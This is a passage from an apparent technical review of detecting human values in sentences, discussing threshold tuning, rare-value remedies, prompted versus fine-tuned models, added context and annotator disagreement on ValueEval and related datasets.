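Suppose a phrase occurs in 30% of the sentences that express a value and in 1% of those that don't, a likelihood ratio of 30. If 2% of sentences express the value, then in a sample of 10,000 the phrase occurs in 60 sentences that express it and 98 that don't, so a sentence containing the phrase expresses the value with probability 60/158, or 0.38. If 9% of sentences express the value, the counts are 270 and 91, and the probability is 0.75. The phrase is equally informative in both cases, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 assigns the label only when the value is more common.

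The same arithmetic applies when a model is used on a new corpus. If 9% of the training sentences express a value, the model gives a probability of 0.5 to a sentence with a likelihood ratio of about 10. If only 2% of the sentences in the new corpus express the value, the correct probability for that sentence is about 0.17, and the model will assign the label too often. It will assign the label too rarely if the value is more common in the new corpus than in the training data. This correction assumes that people express the value in much the same words in both corpora, which may not hold for news reports and private messages.

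### The threshold that maximises F1

Lipton and colleagues showed in 2014 that the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 that the model can reach. The reason is fairly simple. F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2 × correct positive predictions / (sentences marked + sentences that carry the label)

Suppose the model marks one more sentence, which has probability *p* of carrying the label. On average, the numerator of F1 grows by 2*p*, and the denominator grows by 1. F1 therefore increases only if *p* is greater than half its current value. A model that marks sentences from most to least probable should stop when the probability falls to half the F1 it has reached. If the best attainable F1 is 0.4, the threshold should be 0.2. The threshold should never exceed 0.5, because F1 can't exceed 1.

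The result holds only if the probabilities are accurate, so that, for example, about a fifth of the sentences with a probability of 0.2 carry the label. It also applies to one value at a time, so the best macro-F1 usually requires a different threshold for each value. Because researchers can rarely count on accurate probabilities, they try many thresholds on a validation set kept out of the training data and apply the best one unchanged to the test set.

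### What tuning the threshold gained

*Human Values in a Single Sentence* measures the effect of this step separately from other improvements. Yeste and Rosso split the 74,231 ValueEval'24 sentences as the competition had, into 44,758 for training, 14,904 for validation and 14,569 for testing. They trained DeBERTa-base, a medium-sized encoder, with binary cross-entropy and no extra weight for rare values. They repeated the training with three random seeds, which control things like the order of the examples. They then chose a single threshold for all nineteen values and repeated the procedure with another encoder, RoBERTa-base.

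| Encoder | Macro-F1 at 0.5 | Macro-F1 with tuned threshold | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base | 0.282 | 0.315 | 0.033 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.267 | 0.309 | 0.043 |

The gain appeared with every seed and both encoders and required no further training, which is solid evidence that a threshold of 0.5 suppresses something the models have learned. But the threshold explains only part of the poor performance, since the score after tuning is still low, at 0.315.

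In Yeste and Rosso's reference run, DeBERTa's tuned threshold was 0.30, which is higher than Lipton and colleagues' rule would suggest. The rule gives 0.29 for the value that the model detected best, with an F1 of 0.58, and much lower thresholds for most values. The model's probabilities were therefore probably too high for many of the sentences near the threshold. The best threshold also varied from 0.15 to 0.30 between versions of the model, so researchers have to tune it again for each new version.

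Yeste and Rosso also gave DeBERTa extra information. One version used LIWC-22, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological and linguistic categories. Another used topics a program found in the training sentences, and a third used the two previous sentences and their value labels. With tuned thresholds, these versions scored 0.320, 0.320 and 0.317. The average gains over plain DeBERTa were at most 0.005, and each version scored lower than plain DeBERTa with at least one of the three seeds. The gains may be real, but three seeds are too few to tell.

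The version with the LIWC-22 dictionary and a tuned threshold scores 0.038 more than plain DeBERTa at a threshold of 0.5, but 0.033 of that comes from tuning the threshold and only 0.005 from the dictionary. Yeste and Rosso suggest that word lists add so little because they mainly help with values that have a distinctive vocabulary, such as the protection of nature, and the encoder already detects those well. The third version was handicapped because it was trained with the correct labels of the previous sentences but tested with predicted ones, which are often wrong.

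The highest score, 0.332, came from an ensemble that averaged the probabilities of three DeBERTa models: the plain one, the one with LIWC-22 and the one with previous sentences. It beat its best member by 0.012, a difference that was statistically reliable when Yeste and Rosso resampled the test sentences, although they built the ensemble from only one seed. The ensemble takes three times as much computation as a single model, while tuning a threshold takes almost none.

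### Where these scores stand

In the 2023 ValueEval competition, which used the Touché23-ValueEval arguments, the winning team reached a macro-F1 of 0.56. The 2024 task was harder because systems had to label single sentences and most values were rarer. The four highest team scores that year were 0.39, 0.35, 0.28 and 0.28 (Touché, 2024). All scores in the next table are for the 2024 test set.

| System | Language of the sentences | Macro-F1 |
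|---|---|---|
| Winning team, best run | Original languages | 0.39 |
| Winning team, best runs in English | English translation | 0.37 |
| Yunis | Original languages | 0.35 |
| Yeste and Rosso, ensemble (2026) | English translation | 0.332 |
| Yeste and Rosso, DeBERTa with tuned threshold (2026) | English translation | 0.315 |
| Third-placed team | English translation | 0.28 |
| Organisers' BERT baseline | English translation | 0.24 |
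| Organisers' random baseline | English translation | 0.06 |

Yeste and Rosso describe 0.28, the score of their own earlier system, as the best official result in English. In *Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché* (2024), however, the competition winners Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues report 0.37 for four of their runs on the English translation. Tuning the threshold therefore lifts an ordinary DeBERTa above the third-placed system, but not to the level of the best English systems.

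Legkas and colleagues used larger encoders and more powerful hardware, added the previous sentences to the input, and tuned a separate threshold for each value, but they didn't measure how much each choice contributed. They preferred separate thresholds because these scored highest on the validation set. However, nineteen thresholds tuned on a set of sentences will always score at least as well on those sentences as a single threshold. Whether they also score better on new sentences depends on how much data there is for each value. Only 43 sentences in the validation set express humility, so the best threshold for humility may reflect chance features of those sentences.

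### When too few examples are the problem

A lower threshold can only help if the model ranks sentences that express the value above most others. Suppose two models score the same 10,000 sentences, 200 of which express a value. Neither model gives any sentence a probability above 0.5, so both have a recall of zero at that threshold. The threshold is then lowered until each model marks its 300 most probable sentences. The first model finds 120 of the 200, for an F1 of 0.48. The second finds 6, as many as expected by chance, for an F1 of 0.02. The first model had learned to recognize the value, but this didn't show in its recall at 0.5. The second had learned nothing useful and needs more or better examples.

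DeBERTa had 107 humility sentences to learn from, and its F1 for humility was only 0.02 even after tuning. Legkas and colleagues scored zero for humility in some runs and no more than 0.11 in any, even when humility had its own threshold. *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yunis left humility out of his system altogether. This had little effect on his macro-F1, because even an F1 of 0.15 for humility would have added less than 0.01.

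Touché notes that GPT-4o was the best at detecting humility, though it worked from written descriptions of the values and didn't use those 107 sentences or any other labelled examples. This fits the idea that the trained models lacked examples, but the lead is uncertain because GPT-4o's F1 was only 0.15 and the test set has just 31 sentences that express humility. The number of examples also isn't the only factor, since DeBERTa detected concern for nature better than any other value after training on only 918 sentences that expressed it.

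### Class weights, resampling and other remedies

Class weights are a common remedy for rare labels. They multiply the loss for missing a rare value by a weight *w*, which researchers often set to the number of negative examples divided by the number of positive ones. At a prevalence of 2%, *w* would be 49. For a group of sentences of which a share *q* carry the value, the average loss becomes

−*wq* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

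and the best output is now

*p* = *wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*)

In a perfectly trained model, the weight multiplies the predicted odds by *w*, so a threshold of 0.5 has the same effect as a threshold of 1/(1 + *w*) without the weight, which is 0.02 if *w* is 49. For such a model, using class weights is equivalent to lowering the threshold. Class weights can still affect what a real model learns, because they change how strongly each example influences training.

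Legkas and colleagues conclude that class weights helped with rare values but didn't improve overall performance. One of their English models scored 0.37 overall both with and without weights. Its F1 for humility was 0.11 with weights and 0.05 without, a difference that one or two test sentences could produce. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the unweighted model was also trained on the validation sentences. Both models used a separate threshold for each value, which may have left little for the weights to correct.

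Researchers have also designed more elaborate losses for rare labels. Legkas and colleagues tested four of them, including focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies confidently. Plain binary cross-entropy did better than all four. In the 2023 competition, the third-placed team used a class-balanced loss and scored 0.54, slightly behind the winners. But both teams ahead of it had changed the default threshold. The winners chose one threshold to maximise F1, and the runners-up used 0.2.

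Resampling changes the training data instead of the loss. Down-sampling discards examples without the value until the two groups are about equal. This shifts the ideal odds much as a class weight does, but leaves less data to learn from. With 200 positive examples among 10,000 sentences, the model would train on only 400. Zaikis, Stefanidis and colleagues (2023), in *Aristoxenus at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, found that down-sampling improved predictions for some values and worsened them for others.

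Zaikis and colleagues combined resampling with a separate model for each value. For each of the twenty value categories, they trained one model on all the data and another on down-sampled data. They chose the final label by majority vote among these two sets of models and a third set containing the better of the two models for each value. The system scored 0.47, compared with 0.42 for the organisers' BERT baseline and 0.56 for the winners. A single model for all the values gave the worst results in their experiments, but separate models are not necessary for a good score, since the winning team combined twelve models that each predicted all the values.

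The results for individual values are more mixed than the average suggests. Zaikis and colleagues' system improved on the BERT baseline's F1 for humility (from 0.07 to 0.27) and interpersonal conformity (from 0.23 to 0.52). For dominance, F1 fell from 0.29 to 0.07, below the 0.13 a model would get by assigning that value to every argument. The system also used a different encoder and an extra stage of training, so the improvements can't all come from the separate models.

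A researcher could address the shortage by asking a language model to write hundreds of sentences that express humility, but there is little measured evidence on whether this works for value data. Yeste and Rosso tried a simple form of data augmentation, which adds artificially created examples to the training set, and dropped it because it didn't consistently improve the validation score. Their result doesn't rule out better methods. However, generated sentences may not express the intended value. When Han and colleagues worked on Value Portrait, few of GPT-4o's answers matched the value they were meant to express. Merging the nineteen values into the four higher-order ones also gives each label more examples, but it removes the distinctions between narrower values.

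### Prompted models

A prompted model doesn't need a large training set of labelled sentences, so it should suit rare values. Yeste and Rosso tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The best, Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.238 with definitions of the values, twenty labelled examples and a separate filter for sentences that seemed to express no value. Without the filter it scored 0.233. Training a small set of added weights on the labelled sentences gave 0.236. Combining the prompted and trained versions gave 0.277, slightly lower than plain DeBERTa at a threshold of 0.5.

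The wording of the prompt made a large difference. With no examples, Ministral 8B's validation scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.177 across four prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 0.037 to 0.091. Including definitions of the values helped three of the four models. More examples generally helped too, but the models still scored well below DeBERTa.

One disadvantage of these models is that they output a list of values, which gives a yes or no for each value but no usable probability. Yeste and Rosso found that tuning thresholds had little effect on this output. Another likely disadvantage is that a prompt with a few examples doesn't show how rare each value is in the corpus. A trained encoder learns this from tens of thousands of sentences, most of which don't express a given value.

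Experiments in *Eric Fromm at Touché* (Mishra and Morren, 2024) show how much rarity matters. Mishra and Morren tested prompted models on small validation sets in which about half the sentences expressed the value in question. GPT-3.5, asked about one value at a time and given six examples, scored 0.63 on these sets. The same approach scored 0.23 on the full test set, where values appear at their natural frequency. GPT-4o scored 0.25 on the test set with a different prompt, which described all the values and asked for only one per sentence. Mishra and Morren suggest that GPT-3.5's score fell because the validation and test sets differ in the values and words they contain.

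Prevalence alone can produce such a fall. Suppose a model finds 70% of the sentences that express a value and wrongly marks 10% of the others. In a balanced set, its precision is 0.88 and its F1 is 0.78. Among 10,000 sentences with a prevalence of 2%, it marks 140 sentences correctly and 980 wrongly, so its precision drops to 0.13 and its F1 to 0.21, even though its error rates on sentences with and without the value are unchanged. But this model over-predicts the rare value, whereas a trained model under-predicts it at a threshold of 0.5. Llama 3 70B had the highest score on the balanced sets, 0.70, but Mishra and Morren didn't run it on the full test set, so that score is weak evidence of how it would do there.

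Prompted models come closer to trained ones on arguments, where each value is more common. Senthilkumar and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 with examples had the same macro-F1 (0.34) and precision (0.39) as a trained BERT on the twenty categories of Webis-ArgValues-22, but higher recall (0.41 compared with 0.30). Training a generative model can also work well on arguments. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Touché23-ValueEval, and it performed comparably to an ensemble of encoders.

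None of these experiments used a frontier model from 2026. Yeste and Rosso tested only models that run on a single graphics card with 8 GB of memory, which excluded large proprietary ones. GPT-4o has the highest score here of any prompted model on the full test set, 0.25, but it dates from 2024, so that score is a poor guide to how well current models would label the same sentences.

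## Values that are implied, and readers who disagree about them

Some rarely expressed values are easy to detect. Concern for nature appears in only 2% of the ValuesML test sentences, yet DeBERTa detects it better than any other value. Self-direction in action is about 75% more common, but DeBERTa's F1 for it is only a third as high. Sentences about nature tend to mention forests, emissions or wildlife, whereas a sentence can express freedom of action in almost any words. Human readers rely on the same clues and often disagree when the clues are faint.

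### Rare values and weakly expressed values

A value is rare in a corpus if few texts carry its label. It is weakly expressed if the texts that carry the label look much like those that don't. The likelihood ratio from the previous section helps separate the two problems. Suppose two values each appear in 2% of sentences. The typical words of one value occur in 60% of the sentences that express it and in 1% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 60, so a sentence with those words expresses the value with probability 0.55. For the other value, the best clue is a word like "help", which occurs in 30% of the sentences that express it and in 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the probability is only 0.06.

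A model learns from examples which words are clues, so more labelled sentences help with a rare value, but much less with a weakly expressed one. A million more examples would make the estimate of 0.06 more precise, but wouldn't raise it unless the model found better clues in the sentence or the surrounding text.

The next table shows prevalence and accuracy for all nineteen values. The shares are based on counts for the ValueEval'24 test set in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026). The middle column gives plain DeBERTa's scores from one run in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, with a threshold of 0.5. The last column gives the best score that any of five other models reached in the newer study, which varied how much text and explanation the models received.

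| Value | Share of test sentences | F1, plain DeBERTa | Best F1, newer study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal security | 7.9% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Conformity to rules | 6.3% | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Achievement | 6.3% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Power over resources | 5.5% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Universalism–concern | 5.0% | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Dominance | 4.3% | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Self-direction–action | 3.5% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stimulation | 2.5% | 0.28 | 0.29 |
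| Personal security | 2.4% | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Benevolence–caring | 2.2% | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Universalism–nature | 2.0% | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Benevolence–dependability | 2.0% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Face | 1.8% | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Tradition | 1.3% | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Interpersonal conformity | 1.3% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Self-direction–thought | 1.2% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Universalism–tolerance | 1.2% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Hedonism | 0.9% | 0.31 | 0.34 |
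| Humility | 0.2% | 0.00 | 0.18 |

DeBERTa tends to get higher F1 scores on more common values. The Spearman correlation between prevalence and F1 is 0.59, so prevalence accounts for about a third of the variation in the ranking (0.59² = 0.35). This estimate is rough because there are only nineteen values, and a 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8. Nature and tradition are the clearest exceptions. Without them the correlation rises to about 0.8, although removing the two worst-fitting values would raise almost any correlation.

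Prevalence doesn't fully explain how well a model learns a value. Tradition, interpersonal conformity and self-direction in thought each appear in 1.2% or 1.3% of the sentences, but DeBERTa scores 0.47 for tradition and only 0.11 and 0.12 for the other two. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* attributes such gaps to vocabulary, because nature and tradition have distinctive words, while the values with the lowest scores are abstract and writers express them in many ways. This is plausible, but label quality could also matter. If annotators agree about tradition more than about interpersonal conformity, a model has more consistent examples of tradition to learn from.

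Humility may suffer from both problems. It is so rare that its low score says little about how clearly people express it.

### Asking first whether a sentence expresses any value

About half of the ValuesML sentences express no value. One option is therefore a presence gate, a separate model that first predicts whether a sentence expresses any value, so that only sentences that pass get value labels. In principle, the gate could remove many false alarms before the harder decision among nineteen values.

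A DeBERTa model trained only to detect whether a sentence expresses any value reached an F1 of about 0.73 on the test set. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* describes the presence of a value as reliably learnable based on this score. That seems too generous, because a model that marked every sentence as expressing a value would already score 0.67, since 51% of the test sentences do. Adding information from word lists and previous sentences made no clear difference to the DeBERTa model's performance.

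The gate's threshold also depended little on the gate's quality. The threshold was chosen for the highest recall among those with a precision of at least 0.40. Marking every sentence gives a precision of 0.51, so the precision requirement excluded almost nothing. As a result, every version used 0.10, the lowest threshold available.

Adding the gate didn't improve the labels. In the fairest comparison, two value models used the same additional word list, the Moral Justification Dictionary, but only one had a gate in front of it. Averaged over three training runs, macro-F1 was 0.316 without the gate and 0.302 with it.

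A gate can only reduce recall, because no later step restores a sentence that it has rejected:

recall with a gate = share of the value's sentences that pass × share of those that the value model marks

If 95 of 100 sentences about nature pass the gate but only 60 of 100 sentences about humility do, even a perfect value model behind the gate would have a recall of just 0.60 for humility. Weakly expressed values are likely to lose the most, since the sentences that express them look more like sentences with no value. Rare values are also at a disadvantage because the gate learns from a single label for "any value". Humility accounts for about 0.4% of the test sentences with that label, compared with 16% for societal security, so a gate can do well on its own task without learning to recognise humility at all.

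*Human Values in a Single Sentence* concludes that the gate's recall limited the results, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The value model behind the gate was trained only on sentences that express at least one value, while the model without a gate was trained on all sentences. Every value was therefore about twice as common in the gated model's training data as in the test set, so it probably gave too high a probability to valueless sentences that the gate let through. Its best threshold was 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the model without a gate, which fits this explanation. The gate's own threshold was 0.10, so it may also have rejected rather few sentences. Adding the same gate to the ungated model, without retraining it, would show how much the gate itself lowers performance.

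### Adding the rest of the document

Many sentences, like the earlier example "It has made little difference", only make sense as part of an article. Yeste and Rosso therefore tested whether models do better when given more of the document, and whether written explanations of the values help.

The models labelled the same target sentences in every condition. The input was the target sentence alone, the target with up to two sentences on each side, or the document. For the encoders, "document" meant as much text around the target as fitted into 824 tokens (words or parts of words). In half of the conditions, the input also included two short entries from a knowledge base that Yeste and Rosso had written by hand. Its 58 entries are 19 definitions of values, 25 guidelines for annotators and 14 comparisons of related values. A search program picked the two entries closest in meaning to the input.

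They trained two encoders, DeBERTa-v3-base and the larger DeBERTa-v3-large, three times each. They also prompted three instruction-tuned models of 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters, without labelled examples. The table gives macro-F1 on the test set.

| Model | Sentence | With entries | Window | With entries | Document | With entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.301 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
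| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.242 | 0.258 | 0.207 | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.215 | 0.241 | 0.193 | 0.218 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.216 | 0.241 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

Adding the document helped both encoders in every training run but made the prompted models worse, especially Qwen, whose score fell from 0.215 to 0.171. An encoder can learn from thousands of examples that the label applies only to the marked sentence, whereas a prompted model has only the instruction and may report values from elsewhere in the article. The large encoder's low score with a window is harder to explain, because the same model did well with even more text. It may reflect a training problem.

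The best result, 0.314, is no better than the 0.315 reported in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, which used an older DeBERTa with a tuned threshold and only the target sentence as input. Adding the document and the knowledge base together improved a weaker baseline but did not beat the earlier score. The two studies used different encoders and training settings, so this comparison doesn't show that context is useless.

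### What the explanations contribute

The entries from the knowledge base raised every score in the table, by 0.013 to 0.030. Either the models used the information about the values in question, or any text about values would have had the same effect. Yeste and Rosso checked by replacing the two selected entries with two random ones from the same knowledge base. With the document as input, the results were:

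| Model | No entries | Random entries | Selected entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.285 | 0.311 | 0.314 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.181 | 0.182 | 0.202 |

Gemma benefited only from relevant entries. Its prompt already had a one-line definition of each value, so random extra definitions added little. DeBERTa gained almost as much from random entries as from selected ones. Yeste and Rosso conclude that the encoder benefits from seeing the definitions during training, whichever ones it sees. This is possible, but varied extra text can also make training more robust, whatever its content. Testing random entries unrelated to values would distinguish between these explanations.

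The search was fairly crude. When the query was the target sentence, 41% of the labelled sentences got at least one entry, out of two, about a value the annotators had assigned to them, compared with 19% when entries were picked at random. When the query was the whole document, as in DeBERTa's best condition, the share fell to 33%. A better search might help prompted models, but DeBERTa's results give little reason to expect that it would help trained ones.

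### Which values gained from context

Adding the document helped most with values that depend on a social situation. For DeBERTa-v3-base, F1 rose by 0.100 for hedonism, 0.089 for face and 0.086 for tradition. A sentence in which a minister declines to comment may express face if the article is about a scandal, but not if it is about a holiday. F1 for nature rose by only 0.017, probably because sentences that express it are clear enough by themselves.

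These gains are useful mainly as a ranking. The nineteen should average 0.025, the overall improvement in macro-F1, but they average 0.048, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same runs. The gain for hedonism is also uncertain because that value has only 125 test sentences.

The knowledge base instead helped most with caring (0.064), stimulation (0.062) and face (0.060). Yeste and Rosso suggest that definitions help when a sentence could reasonably fit several values. Interpersonal conformity, self-direction in thought and humility stayed below an F1 of 0.18 in every condition. Adding the document barely changed the score for self-direction in thought, so either the surrounding text rarely contains the missing clue or the encoder couldn't find it.

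The overall gains also came with many new errors. Giving DeBERTa-v3-base the document instead of the sentence changed at least one predicted label for 53% of the test sentences. Of those sentences, 25% became entirely correct and 18% stopped being entirely correct. When Yeste and Rosso then added the knowledge base, the figures were 23% and 20%.

Two sentences from one article show how this happens. In the first, a minister argues that the country needs immigration to maintain its standard of living. Given only the sentence, DeBERTa labelled it as caring. Given the document and two knowledge-base entries on societal security, it correctly labelled it as societal security. In the second, a commissioner admits that the authorities must deal better with irregular arrivals. DeBERTa assigned the correct label, conformity to rules, without the knowledge base, but with the entries it added societal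 security. The extra text had made DeBERTa more likely to predict that value for every sentence in the article, whether or not the sentence expressed it.

### Measuring agreement between readers

All these scores treat the human labels as correct, although another reader might have chosen different ones. Counting how often two readers agree doesn't work well for rare values, for the same reason that accuracy doesn't. If two readers each mark a different 2% of the sentences as personal security, they still agree on 96%.

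Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept marking the same number of texts but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The table shows four invented pairs of readers who each judge 100 sentences for one value.

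| Pair | Both mark | Only A marks | Only B marks | Neither marks | *p*ₒ | *p*ₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly common value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Rare value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Chance agreement | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Different cut-offs | 5 | 15 | 0 | 80 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

For the fairly common value, each reader marks 10 sentences. By chance, both would mark 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the sentences and both would leave out 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. They actually agree on 0.90, which is 0.08 above chance out of a possible 0.18, so kappa is 0.44. The pair judging the rare value agrees on 98% of the sentences, but their kappa is almost the same and depends on just three sentences.

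The last pair may understand the value in the same way. Reader B marks only strong cases, and reader A marks all of those and 15 fainter ones. Kappa is low because the two readers use different thresholds. With yes-or-no labels, a weakly expressed value can therefore produce disagreement even between people who would rank the sentences the same way by how strongly they express it.

### How differently people read the same posts

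Graded ratings avoid the problem of a single cut-off, but they don't make readers agree. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,079 people in the United States to rate posts from X (formerly Twitter). Each person rated 30 posts, giving 32,370 annotations of 5,211 different posts, an average of about six readers per post. Each annotation rates, from 0 to 6, how strongly the post expresses each of nineteen values.

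The posts came from the feeds of 281 other users. Epstein and colleagues removed posts that were hard to understand or unsuitable for annotators, and used GPT-4o to find more posts that might express rare values. The sample therefore can't show how common each value is on X. Annotators had to complete a short training and pass a test first. To save time, they first judged broad groups of values, then rated the narrower values only within the groups they had seen in the post.

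One post pointed out that not every disability is visible. All its readers thought it expressed strong concern for the welfare of all people, and none thought it expressed tradition. They disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be modest about judging others, while others saw little or no humility in it.

Epstein and colleagues measured agreement by calculating the Spearman correlation between two readers' nineteen ratings of a post. The average was only 0.201. The correlation between one reader's ratings and the rounded average of the other readers' ratings of the post was somewhat higher, at 0.260.

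The correlations are low partly because of the measure itself. If one reader gives a single value a 1 and everything else a 0, and another reader does the same for a different value, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that the post expresses almost nothing. If both give nineteen zeros, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the pair drops out. Epstein and colleagues therefore use the correlations to compare readers and models, not to measure absolute levels of agreement.

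They also report how far a typical reader's rating was from the average of the other readers' ratings, in points on the 0 to 6 scale.

| Value | Average distance from other readers |
|---|---|
| Benevolence–caring | 1.62 |
| Humility | 1.62 |
| Benevolence–dependability | 1.51 |
| Universalism–concern | 1.39 |
| Societal security | 1.21 |
| Tradition | 1.17 |
| Universalism–nature | 0.74 |
| Power over resources | 0.69 |
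| Dominance | 0.65 |
| Personal security | 0.41 |

Epstein and colleagues count personal security among the values that people agreed on most, but the distance can't establish this, because it may be small only because few readers saw the value at all. If each reader gave personal security a 4 on a random one in twenty posts and a 0 on the rest, the average distance would be 0.38, close to the reported 0.41, even though the readers would agree only by chance.

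The large distances are more informative. Humility's distance of 1.62 means that many readers must have seen it in posts where others saw little of it. Humility also had the least consistent questionnaire items and the lowest F1 in the news and manifesto sentences. Its rarity in those sentences could explain the low F1, but not why readers disagree so much about the posts. They may disagree because the concept itself is hard to define.

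### Predicting a particular reader's judgement

A reader's own values explain part of the disagreement. For eight of the nineteen values, including both kinds of security, how strongly a person held the value predicted how likely they were to see it in a post. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about one such result. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their values onto what they read. Some people may also give high ratings to everything, both in the questionnaire and when rating posts, which could contribute to the link.

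If readers differ in predictable ways, a model can try to predict which values a particular person will see in a post. Epstein and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts that readers had mostly agreed about. This model gives the same answer for everyone, so they then adjusted its answers for each person using 25 calibration questions, each asking how strongly a certain post expresses a certain value.

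The questions came from a preliminary study in which 51 people rated the same 30 posts. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers, identified 25 patterns that covered 86% of the disagreement. For each pattern, Epstein and colleagues chose the post-value pair that represented it most strongly. They then trained one random forest, an average of many decision trees, for each value. Each forest predicts a person's rating from the shared model's predictions and that person's 25 answers.

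| Compared with an individual reader | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| Average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on shared ratings | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

The personalised model matched a reader's judgements more closely than another reader did. Most of this advantage came from the shared model, whose correlation with the reader was 0.093 higher than another reader's. Personalisation added a further 0.040. The personalised model made its largest adjustments to humility, caring and dependability, the three values on which readers differed most.

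Even the gain of 0.040 may not be due entirely to the readers' answers. The random forests were trained on ratings of 3,000 posts, five times as many as the shared model, so they might have improved its predictions without any personal information. The test posts were new, but the people who rated them had also rated training posts, so the model might do less well for people outside the training data. The calibration questions also left out several values, including humility and societal security.

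### Noise or real differences

Researchers can treat disagreement as noise, assuming that a text either expresses a value or doesn't, and that annotators make mistakes because they are tired, hurried or unsure of the definition. Such mistakes limit the score that even a perfect model can get. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 sentences express a value, and an annotator finds 140 of them and wrongly marks 49 others. A model that marked exactly the right 200 sentences would match 140 of the annotator's 189 labels, for an F1 of 0.72. The published scores for most values are much lower, so noise of this size would explain only part of the shortfall from a perfect score.

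On the other view, known as perspectivism, both readers of the disability post may be right, because they have different ideas of what humility includes. Epstein and colleagues favour this view. Their evidence partly supports it, since disagreement that was pure noise wouldn't be related to the readers' own values.

The personalised model's score of 0.334 is weaker evidence. If two readers' ratings consist of a shared judgement plus independent noise, and correlate at 0.201, a perfect estimate of the shared judgement would correlate with each of them at √0.201, or about 0.45. A better shared model might therefore reach 0.334 without using any information about the reader. The real limit is probably lower than 0.45, because the same assumptions predict a correlation of about 0.33 between one reader's ratings and the average of five others', and the study found 0.26. It is therefore unclear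 whether any shared model could match the personalised one.

A more direct test would be to have the same people rate the same posts again a few weeks later. If their new ratings matched their earlier ones no better than they matched other people's, the disagreement between raters would be mostly noise. If they matched their own earlier ratings much better, the disagreement would reflect stable differences in how people read the posts.

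### Soft labels and personal labels

The choice between these views affects what a model should learn from. Many datasets combine several readers' judgements into one label by majority vote, which works against weakly expressed values. Suppose five readers judge each sentence independently, and a sentence gets the label if at least three see the value.

| Share of all readers who would see the value | Chance that the sentence gets the label |
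|---|---|
| 80% | 94% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 20% | 6% |

Majority voting can make a weakly expressed value look rare. If 80% of readers usually recognise one value but only 20% recognise another, the first gets about sixteen times as many labels from the same number of sentences expressing each. ValueNet also favours clear cases, because it keeps only scenarios on which at least three of four workers agreed.

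A soft label records the share of readers who saw the value. If two of five readers see security in a sentence, its soft label is 0.4, whereas a majority vote would make it 0. The usual loss, binary cross-entropy, works unchanged with soft labels, and for this sentence it is lowest when the model predicts 0.4. Training therefore treats the sentence differently from one in which nobody sees security. With only five readers, however, the share is a rough estimate. If 40% of all readers would see the value, there is an 8% chance that none of the five does.

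Soft labels suit both views of disagreement but don't distinguish between them. A label of 0.4 could mean that two readers in five define security broadly, or that all five were unsure about the sentence and more or less guessed. Personal labels record who gave each answer, so a model can learn that a certain reader tends to see security where others don't. This requires several judgements from every reader and some information about any new reader, such as the 25 calibration answers. That effort makes sense for a tool that sorts one person's feed by the values they see in it. For a study of newspaper archives, where no particular reader matters, the share of readers who see a value is probably more useful.

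## Confusion between neighbouring values

Models still get many values wrong when every value is equally common. In about half of these errors, the model picks a neighbour of the correct value on the Schwartz circle. For example, it may mistake a text about equal rights for one about kindness, or a text about obeying rules for one about safety. Because the theory predicts which values are close, researchers have tried building the circle into their models, but so far this has had almost no effect on accuracy.

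### A test with 100 texts per value

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) tested instruction-tuned models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. The prompt listed the values' names without definitions and asked for the three that the text expressed most clearly, best match first. For example, one text says that people have to study and gain knowledge by themselves, and the correct answer is self-direction.

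The main analysis covers 20 of the 21 models tested, leaving out one that gave a usable answer for only 58% of the texts. The 20 models ranked the correct value first in 68.3% of cases and in the top three in 89.2%, compared with 10% and 30% for guessing. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, ranked the correct value first for 85.9% of the texts.

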